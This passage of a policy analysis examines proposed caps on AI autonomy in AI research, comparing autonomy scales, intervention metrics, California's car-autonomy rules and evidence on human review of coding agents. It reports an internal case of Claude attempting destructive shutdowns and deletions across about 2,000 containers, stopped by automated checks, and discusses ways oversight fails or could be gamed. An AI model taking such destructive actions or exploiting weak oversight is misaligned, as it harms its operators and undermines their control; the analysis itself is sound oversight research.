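Anthropic already grades its own research on a scale of AI automation. The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The paper divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they arise, and rates each one from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic labels these levels AL0 to AL5.

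| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Occasionally looks things up, suggests ideas or polishes text | Work as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of a task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and put the parts together |
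| AL4, leads | Completes most of a task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies this scale to the company's own work and calls the result the R&D Automation Index. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3. None was at AL5, which would require Claude to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement. People therefore still made the requests and approved the results in the 26% that Claude led.

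These figures show that the effect of a cap depends heavily on the level chosen. A law capping AI development at AL3 would have forbidden less than 1% of Anthropic's work in February and about a quarter of it by August. A cap at AL4 would have forbidden nothing in either month. Even the definition of AL5 is slightly uncertain, because Epoch AI includes work with "little or no human involvement" and Mint's account allows none. A project in which a researcher spent five minutes checking the final result could be AL5 by Epoch AI's definition and AL4 by Mint's.

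Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A "looks good" message doesn't show whether the engineer read the code. Epoch AI also calls its original ratings quite subjective. Even a crude index can reveal a trend if the company applies it consistently, and a rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to come only from rating errors unless the method changed. The ratings would be harder to use in a prosecution, which would depend on the rating of a single project.

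Outside experts with good access might still disagree with a company about whether its models have crossed a line. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators, who had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But they thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That threshold isn't an autonomy level, so the case is only a parallel. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it.

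Asking employees wouldn't solve the problem. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey of how staff used a model. METR said the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and its previous research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Engineers would presumably also struggle to say whether their agents "led" or "collaborated" last month.

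Autonomy labels can mislead because two scales can put the same agent at different levels. In *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) grade software agents from AL0 to AL4 by four kinds of authority. An AL0 tool has none, and an AL1 assistant can only make suggestions. An AL2 agent may carry out a task that someone assigns, an AL3 agent may also divide the task and start subtasks, and an AL4 agent may also change who takes part and how they work together. So an agent that only completes a large assigned task could be AL2 on this scale and AL4 on Anthropic's.

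### One overnight run on eight scales

At 6 p.m. an engineer at an AI laboratory asks an agent to make a piece of training code run faster, then goes home. The agent starts twenty sub-agents, each of which tries a different change and times the result. The agent combines the best changes, runs the tests and finishes at 2 a.m. The engineer could have messaged it or stopped it from her phone, but she didn't check on it. At 9 a.m. she reads the changes and approves them for the shared codebase.

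One scale in the comparison, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), is for companies that build their own agents. It treats Feng and colleagues' L5 as high risk, L3 and L4 as medium, and L1 and L2 as low. It also scores an agent on twelve dimensions, including how easily people can undo its actions and how many other agents it controls. One high score puts the agent in the highest of three tiers, so low scores on other dimensions can't offset it.

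| Scale | Grade of the overnight run | Reason | Would a ban on the top level forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 for the merge, 7 or 8 for the rest | The merge waited for her, but the other steps didn't | No |
| OECD | In the loop for the merge, out of the loop for the rest | Nobody was watching overnight | Yes, if the unwatched part counts |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 3 or 4 out of 5 | The agent worked alone, but the final decision was hers | No |
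| Morris and colleagues | 2 or 4 out of 5 | She invoked it, and it then drove the work | No |
| Feng and colleagues | L4 out of 5 | It involved her only for approval | No |
| Epoch AI and Anthropic | AL4 out of 5 | She made a high-level request and approved the output | No |
| Hasan and colleagues | AL3 or AL4 out of 4 | It divided the job and brought in other agents | Yes, if adding sub-agents changes who takes part |
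| Liu and colleagues | High, the top of 3 tiers | It directed a fleet of agents with no real-time oversight | Yes |

The grades differ partly because the scales measure different things. Feng and colleagues grade the design, so an agent that would have accepted a message stays below L5 even though nobody sent one. An inspector using the OECD scale would check whether anyone could have stepped in, and might argue that a sleeping engineer with a phone was still on the loop. For Liu and colleagues, the twenty sub-agents would be enough to determine the tier. Their rules also give a system of several agents the highest tier of any agent in it.

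A similar overnight job on a bank's payroll program would get nearly the same grades, so a cap limited to AI development would also need a separate definition of AI development. By Feng and colleagues' definition, the user of each sub-agent is the agent that started it, so the sub-agents could have worked at L3 all night, consulting that "user", while every person involved was asleep.

### Counting hours, interventions and approvals

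A law might avoid the scales by limiting something an inspector can count. The time an agent works unattended seems the simplest choice, but it can be measured in different ways. The engineer was away for 15 hours, while the main agent ran for eight. If each sub-agent ran for three hours, the agents worked a combined 68 hours. The run would comply with a 12-hour limit on the main agent's running time, but would break a 12-hour limit on the engineer's absence or on the agents' combined hours.

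An hour limit would also weaken as models got faster, since a better agent might finish the same job within the limit. METR's measurements of task length wouldn't help, because they are based on how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. A company could also restart the count by having a night-shift employee press a button every few hours.

Counting interventions is closer to what supporters of a cap care about. Lassiter and Bent give two formulas for this:

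$$\text{Intervention rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i \qquad\qquad \text{Interventions per step}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}H_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}T_i}$$

N is the number of tasks. On the natural reading, hᵢ is 1 if a person stepped in on task i and 0 otherwise, Hᵢ is the number of times someone stepped in, and Tᵢ is the number of steps the agent took. Approving the agent's work and undoing it both count as interventions. If the whole night was one task, the engineer's approval gives an intervention rate of 100%. If each sub-agent's job was a separate task, the rate over 21 tasks is about 5%. Measured by steps, she intervened in about 0.02% of the 6,000, while a programmer who approves five of the 25 steps in a login fix intervenes in 20%.

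A low intervention rate can mean that the agent did excellent work or that nobody was paying attention. If a law set a minimum rate, companies could meet it by having agents ask permission for trivial changes, such as renaming variables. The law would also have to specify that interventions come from people. Mint reports that software at Anthropic checks every agent's actions before they take effect, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 decisions in August. If those blocks counted as interventions, a run that no person looked at could qualify as supervised.

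A more practical rule would list the actions that need a person's approval and leave the rest unrestricted. The list might include merging code into the program that trains frontier models, starting a training run above a certain size, and changing the tests that a new model has to pass. Hasan and colleagues support this approach, because they treat autonomy as dependent on the task and its context, and attach rules such as human approval before deployment to particular tasks. An inspector could then check individual approvals without having to grade the agent's autonomy over a whole night of work.

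The overnight run would comply if the law required approval only for the merge. If it also required approval for starting other agents, the main agent would have had to contact the engineer soon after 6 p.m., unless the law let her approve "up to twenty sub-agents" before leaving. Much would depend on how far in advance and how broadly a person could approve actions. Feng and colleagues warn that it can be hard to tell which actions are consequential. A list of actions that need approval settles that question before the work begins, so an agent could still do something important that nobody had thought to include.

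In their 2025 paper *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon and colleagues proposed inspecting the code that runs an agent, essentially its harness, and scoring how much the agent can affect and how much oversight the code provides. This is cheaper and safer than running a possibly dangerous agent. In the overnight case, an inspector would see that the harness can start sub-agents and that merges need approval. The inspector might miss permissions that the engineer granted in a settings file that evening, or a plain-English instruction to keep going without asking. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it doesn't capture how the user and agent interact.

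Records of those dealings would fill some of the gap. In its January *Economic Index report*, Anthropic (2026) measured how much autonomy people gave Claude by having Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts. A regulator could apply the same method to far more runs than inspectors could read. But the ratings would again come from an AI system, and a company that knew the questions could train its staff to write messages that produced the answers it wanted.

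### How Tesla stayed outside California's rules

California already regulates cars by their level of autonomy. A 2012 state law covers technology that can drive a car without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles later tied its permits for testing and selling such cars to SAE levels 3, 4 and 5. A level 2 system doesn't need a permit because the driver is supposed to be watching.

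The line therefore depends more on what a car's maker expects of the driver than on what the car can do. Under the SAE standard, the manufacturer assigns the level based on its design intent, not on a measurement. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, Tesla's lawyers wrote that its new feature for driving on city streets was level 2 and would still be level 2 when released to the public. Meanwhile, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was predicting full autonomy. A DMV memo from March 2021 records a Tesla engineer admitting that one of Musk's tweets did not match "engineering reality".

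Customers could then use the feature on public streets without Tesla needing a permit for autonomous vehicles. In 2023, Mercedes-Benz needed one to offer a level 3 system that worked only in daylight on certain highways, at up to 40 miles per hour. The Mercedes system did much less but faced stricter rules because the driver was allowed to look away. The stricter rules were reasonable, since a driver who may look away is relying entirely on the car. But drivers also look away when they aren't supposed to. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the federal road-safety regulator concluded that its checks on drivers' attention could be inadequate.

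The DMV did not always accept that a human supervisor exempted a car from its rules. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos with an employee behind the wheel. It had no permit and argued that it needed none, because the cars couldn't drive without a person monitoring them. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars within a week. Uber was plainly developing a car that would eventually need no driver, so the employee's presence was not enough to exempt them.

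AI companies could make Tesla's argument about coding agents. A laboratory could declare that an engineer supervises every long run and keep the same declared autonomy level while its agents took over more of the work. A regulator that could follow the Uber precedent instead might treat the engineer as temporary if the company planned to remove her. The law would have to specify which approach applied, because a company that writes about automating all of its research would be classified very differently under each.

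California tried to deal with Tesla in other ways. In January 2022 the DMV told the company that it was reconsidering the classification, citing federal investigations and videos of dangerous use. That July it formally accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". The same year, the legislature passed a law against marketing a partly automated car as autonomous. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was misleading. The following February, after Tesla changed the marketing, the DMV dropped its threat to suspend the company's licence to sell cars. These measures limited what Tesla could call the system but didn't change the level 2 exemption.

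For years, California also required companies with testing permits to report how often a test driver took over or the system handed back control. The figures were hard to compare because companies drove on different roads and had some discretion over which takeovers to report. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, said in 2020 that the figures gave no relevant insight into its cars' abilities. The requirement didn't cover Tesla's customers, so the state didn't get similar figures for the cars that most needed their drivers' attention.

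The levels worked better where they matched something anyone could see. California has a separate permit for testing cars with no driver inside, and a police officer can tell whether the driver's seat is empty. A law that required approval for listed actions could give AI inspectors something similarly clear to check, provided the company couldn't forge the approval records.

Since 2021 the federal regulator has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving level 2 systems or more automated ones, so the requirement doesn't depend on the line between levels 2 and 3. It includes crashes in which the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, so a company can't avoid reporting by having the system hand back control just before impact. A law on AI development could similarly require reports of serious incidents from every long agent run, whether or not the company says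 someone was supervising it.

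## Whether a supervising person controls or slows the work

Supporters of an autonomy cap hope that requiring a person's approval will have two effects. The person might catch a bad step before the agent takes it, and the time she needs might keep AI development from moving too fast for regulators. But approval can slow the work without making it any safer, as when a reviewer leaves a request in her inbox all morning and then approves it unread.

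### Whether people catch bad steps

In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues studied how people supervise machines. Students did a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges, and some had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. Students with the aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about two-thirds of its users followed it, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

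Later research found the same over-reliance in experts. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that practice and instructions don't reliably correct it. People have little reason to check an aid that is nearly always right, so their supervision of coding agents may get worse as the agents improve at programming.

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, applied this research to law in 2022. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use, and concluded that people mostly can't provide that oversight. Some of the policies forbid decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an official can comply by signing everything. A ban on "fully autonomous" self-improvement would work in much the same way.

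Green also thinks such policies can do harm. A government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person supervising it, and that person may then take the blame for mistakes she had no real chance of catching. He would require the institution to prove beforehand that its form of oversight works. His examples are government decisions about people, which are often hard to test or reverse. Supervision might work better for coding agents, because a programmer can test code and usually undo a change.

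The best figures on how people supervise coding agents come from Anthropic, which sells one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That doesn't prove they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests were bad. But many users have stopped looking at the requests. Nearly half have written standing rules that let the agent run any command or almost any, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic's engineers, calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue".

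Anthropic tested people's attention directly by having a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which software, instead of a person, checks each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

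A person working alongside the software would have added very little. The software alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 and let 110 through.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose. An engineer protecting her own training run might check more carefully. The study also used obviously dangerous commands. Supporters of a narrow ban worry more about subtle faults, such as a test that rewards cheating, and the study doesn't show whether people or software would notice those. If the checking software missed the same faults as the agent, a person might be the only independent check.

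In August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's non-enterprise plans. It is also the default for the company's own use of Claude Code. In one long internal session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers (isolated units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A law that made an engineer approve every command instead of auto mode would probably let more dangerous commands through. The law could require both, but on Anthropic's figures, having an engineer approve each command would add almost nothing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

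### One reviewer and a hundred agents

A person who supervises 100 agents over an eight-hour day has 4.8 minutes for each agent. In that time she has to work out what the agent was trying to do, read its changes and decide whether its tests prove anything. SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, studied reviews at Cisco in 2006 and advised reading no faster than about 500 lines of code an hour. At that speed, she could read about 40 lines in 4.8 minutes.

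Few companies give one reviewer 100 agents, but the pressure on reviewers has already grown. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, the sets of changes that developers submit for addition to the shared code.

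| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI probably doesn't account for all of that. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They warn that the exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

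The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The decline in review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated review may have made up for the missing human review, or much of the human review may never have caught anything. He and colleagues see the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures miss some defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The measures would also miss the faults that matter most in AI development. If an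 agent filtered training data in a way that taught the next model to deceive people, nothing would crash, and nobody would have a reason to undo the change.

AI developers seem to review some of their code even less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate was below 30%.

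That last figure needs care, because people reviewed only about half of the same group's work in early 2024, before such agents were in use. The gap between AI-written and other code also disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. A few very productive people may account for most of the unreviewed code, and if so, a regulator would know where to look. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of merged pull requests written with AI received no review or comment from anyone other than the person who wrote them. Contributors with little stake in a project got their AI-assisted work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

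### How much a human share limits speed

A supervisor who catches nothing could still slow AI development. Amdahl's law can be used to calculate by how much. Some participants at the workshop in Georgetown used the same law to argue that bottlenecks would restrain automated research.

Take a research project that needs one year when people do all the work. A law now says that people must still do a share *h* of that original work, at their original pace, and AI does the rest *s* times faster. The human part takes *h* of a year and the AI part takes (1 − *h*)/*s*. If the two parts can't overlap, the speed-up is the original year divided by the new total:

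$$\text{Speed-up}=\frac{1}{h+\frac{1-h}{s}}$$

If people do a tenth of a year-long project and AI does the rest ten times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of a year, or just under ten weeks. That is a speed-up of about 5.3. The human tenth still takes a tenth of a year however fast the AI becomes, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

| Share of the original work people must do | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Limit however fast the AI |
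|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

So a law could limit the speed of research by reserving part of the work for people, but that part would have to be large. To guarantee that research at most doubled in speed, people would have to keep doing half of the work. No proposal for a narrow ban would require nearly that much. A tenfold limit would still let a company do ten years of research in one, which would do little to reassure people who worry about whether evaluators can keep up.

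Approval is also different from doing a share of the work. If a project used to take 1,000 hours and the law only requires a manager to spend one hour approving the result, the work can speed up by a factor of at most 1,000. Companies could raise that limit by having several people work at the same time. In the overnight example, the agent's finished changes waited seven hours for the engineer to come to work, but a colleague in another time zone could have approved them at once.

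A minimum human share would have no effect while people had to do more than the minimum anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on the company's internal measurements, estimates that in October its agents completed by themselves 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If people had to do all the failed tasks by hand, agents could have sped up such work by a factor of at most about 1.3 in March and 1.9 in October. These limits are too low, because researchers also use agents on tasks that agents can't finish alone. But the calculation shows that, for now, the agents' failures require far more human work than a legal minimum of 10% would.

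OpenAI's agents also succeeded unevenly, at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. By the formula, most of the time is soon spent on the parts of the work that AI can't speed up, so even perfect monitoring would make the whole project only a little faster.

Better models can also speed up the part of the work that people do. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that gave people eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older model achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. This was a small test of a single task with a clear score, and METR published it as an unpolished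 note. If the result holds more widely, a law that fixed the number of human hours on a project would become weaker as models improved.

### A doubled pace with people still involved

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the best test so far of whether human involvement slows AI development. METR wanted to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

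Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the central result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Taking the other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

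METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but calls that number very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The reasons for the 80% estimate are hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the causes would have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

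Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index mostly measures tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. However, further automation could make the true acceleration larger than METR's estimate.

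Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, they put their productivity with the best internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to derive a more cautious figure from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code. He calculates that researchers' output must have at least doubled if each line is as good as it was before 2025, but says colleagues at METR disagree.

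Anthropic told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers, not from AI working fully autonomously. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports that people remain in control. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. So the pace roughly doubled at a company where people still made the main decisions. A cap that forbade only fully autonomous AI development would not have prevented any of this, because none of the development was fully autonomous.

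The people supervising Claude may still have affected the speed of the work. There is no comparable company that let its agents work unsupervised, and such a company might have gone even faster, or gone wrong and had to start again. METR's result also doesn't rule out that a stricter cap, such as a law keeping Claude at the "collaborates" level, would have slowed Anthropic down. But even that cap might not have prevented all of the acceleration, because some of it seems to have come before such a law would have forbidden much. The faster trend dates from October 2025, and Claude still led less than 1% of the work in February 2026.

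METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. A ban adopted now could then start to slow the work, because companies would benefit from removing the people it requires them to keep.

### Whether review can be made meaningful

Supporters of human involvement can reply that most of this evidence concerns bad supervision. A person approving her two-hundredth command of the day can't be expected to check it well. A law could instead limit how much a reviewer has to read, hold her responsible for what she approves, and leave people in charge of the goals of the research.

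The easiest improvement is to ask people to approve fewer, more important things. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, and plans may contain more mistakes than commands, but people seem to be reading the plans. Experienced researchers are also still good at the kind of decision a plan covers, since Anthropic's models rarely improved on a researcher's next step when it was already strong. A law that required people to approve research plans, and left approval of individual commands to software, would use people where they are most likely to notice a problem.

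Smaller batches should help with the code itself. SmartBear's study of Cisco suggested that reviewers find fewer faults per line when they review more than about 400 lines at once. SmartBear sold review software, but the advice is plausible and matches common practice. A law could also limit the number of agents that one person may supervise. With ten agents instead of 100, the reviewer would have 48 minutes for each, enough to read about 400 lines at the recommended speed. She would still need to spend that time reading, which is harder to enforce than a limit on the number of agents.

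Making a named person responsible might give her a reason to read what she approves. In a second experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues told some participants they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer of the mistakes that come from over-reliance. The study used a simulated flying task, so it is only modest evidence about engineers who review code for months. Green's warning about blame also applies here, because putting a reviewer's name on the approvals mainly protects the company if it gives her 100 agents and 4.8 minutes for each.

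Green's remedy, requiring the institution to prove that oversight works, could deal with this. A laboratory could regularly slip faulty changes into its reviewers' work, as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous commands, and record how many they caught. Airports similarly add images of weapons to screeners' X-ray pictures. The planted faults might also improve attention. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, people searching pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did. A laboratory could also question reviewers about the work they had approved, which would test for something like the thorough understanding that *Bare Minimum Mitigations* calls for.

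In late 2025 Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta proposed making human involvement an aim of AI research as well as part of its supervision. In their approach, "co-improvement", developers train AI systems to be good at doing AI research with people, from finding ideas to running experiments. They argue that this is easier to achieve than self-improvement and safer, because people take part throughout. Their paper does not test whether it is safer. They also say it would accelerate AI research, so it would be of little help to anyone who wants human involvement to slow the work.

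METR's pilot gives a hint of what the proposal might achieve. The participants directed the work themselves, and a better model let them get much more done in the same time. The pilot didn't test whether they understood the resulting code or would have noticed a hidden fault, which are the reasons for having a person supervise.

Requiring careful review would slow the work more than requiring only a signature. Suppose an engineer would need eight hours to write a 500-line change and needs one hour to review it properly. If she has to review every change before the next one begins, the work can go at most eight times as fast as it did without AI, however quickly the agent writes. If the agent writes ten times as fast as she does, the work would go about 4.4 times as fast. Hiring more reviewers would allow more changes at once, but they would need to understand the code as well as she does.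 The company that He and colleagues studied had good reason to find such people, but its number of reviewers grew by only half while its number of pull requests roughly tripled.

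## Whether commercial pressure would undo a limit

Careful review takes paid hours, so a company that sells coding agents can save its customers money by removing approvals, and its rivals then have to offer the same. An autonomy cap on all agents would limit that saving. A cap on AI development alone would leave ordinary customers free to use agents as they like, but it would restrict the work that AI companies expect to produce their next models.

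### What an approval costs

Suppose a bank's programmer uses an agent for small repairs. Each repair takes the agent half an hour of work and needs ten approvals. She spends a minute on each approval, and the agent waits two minutes before she notices each request, so the repair takes an hour in total. She spends ten minutes on approvals and five reading the result, so by running several repairs at once she can handle at most 32 in an eight-hour day. If the vendor removes the approvals and she reads only the results, she can handle up to 96. A vendor that charges by usage could then sell the bank up to three times as much work without the bank hiring anyone.

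A competitor that kept the ten approvals would have to convince the bank that they were worth three times the staff time. That would be hard when users approve 97% of requests, so the competitor would probably drop them too. A law that applied to every vendor would help, because a careful vendor would no longer lose customers to a careless one. But the bank would still save money with fewer approvals, so it would have a reason to choose the loosest settings the law allowed.

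Customers want to keep some approvals even without a law. TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, an opinion article by the head of product at the software company Gearset, cites a Gearset survey in which trust in AI was 82% for building software but 58% for releasing it. Companies have their own reason to check releases, because a bad one hurts them. The article also cites Salesforce research which found that teams saw returns sooner when they gave agents a narrow task and decided beforehand when to involve a person.

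The same article warns that if agents raise a team's output from 10 changes to 40, the backlog may only move to the reviewers, much as He and colleagues found. Its author wants automated checks that can handle more changes without more staff, though Gearset has an interest in this argument. Commercial pressure therefore seems stronger against approvals during the work than against approval of the finished product.

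### Products that run unattended

The makers of the main coding agents have steadily added ways to run them unattended. The dates below are from their announcements for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

| Date | Product | What became possible |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Codex | Several tasks run at once on OpenAI's computers while the user does something else |
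| June 2025 | Cursor | All users can run agents in the background |
| September 2025 | Claude Code | Background tasks, and checkpoints that restore an earlier version of the code |
| October 2025 | Cursor | Up to eight agents work in parallel |
| February 2026 | Codex | Agents start work on a schedule and leave the results for review |
| February 2026 | Claude Code | Teams of agents divide a job among themselves |

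Automatic approval followed the same course and is now the default on many of Claude Code's plans. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani writes that these features lead to a controlling program that continuously gives agents jobs from a backlog or a schedule, with a person stepping in only when something fails. Osmani borrows the term "management by exception" for this.

The vendors also sell tools for supervision, such as plans for the user to approve and screens for reviewing changes, but some of these tools replace the reviewer. Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed change to its own code, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. When Anthropic applied it to old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that later caused incidents on the company's website.

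### How long people leave agents alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some of the best evidence on how long coding agents work on their own in practice. The researchers timed each Claude Code turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

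By this measure, almost nobody was leaving Claude Code to work all night at the start of the year. But the researchers counted only interactive sessions, so they probably missed many scheduled and overnight jobs, and several features in the table came later. A turn can also get shorter because the model has become faster or has split the job among other agents.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without a jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that its models could already work with more autonomy than people were giving them, and that growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of the increase. If so, a vendor can sell more unattended work without improving the model.

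People also supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, but acknowledges that they may also be attempting harder jobs.

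Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An employer who saw both trends would have little reason to ask for more interventions.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them. The true share is probably lower, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. So supervision was least common on the work most like building an AI system. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, which helps explain why customers accept the risk.

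Anthropic concludes that it is too early to prescribe how people must supervise agents. It argues that requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company profits from less friction, but its test with professional software testers supports the claim about safety. It would prefer rules about whether a person can monitor the agent and intervene. Most vendors could accept such a rule, since an off-switch has almost no effect on customers until they use it.

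In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. If a limit required the agent to ask for approval every five minutes, and each request took a minute, a typical user would spend four hours a week approving requests.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI stand to lose

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, or about $68 billion a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Quarterly results in a prospectus are normally unaudited. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue is less certain. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that it was near $70 billion, which is also unaudited. Annualized figures multiply recent sales and assume that they will continue.

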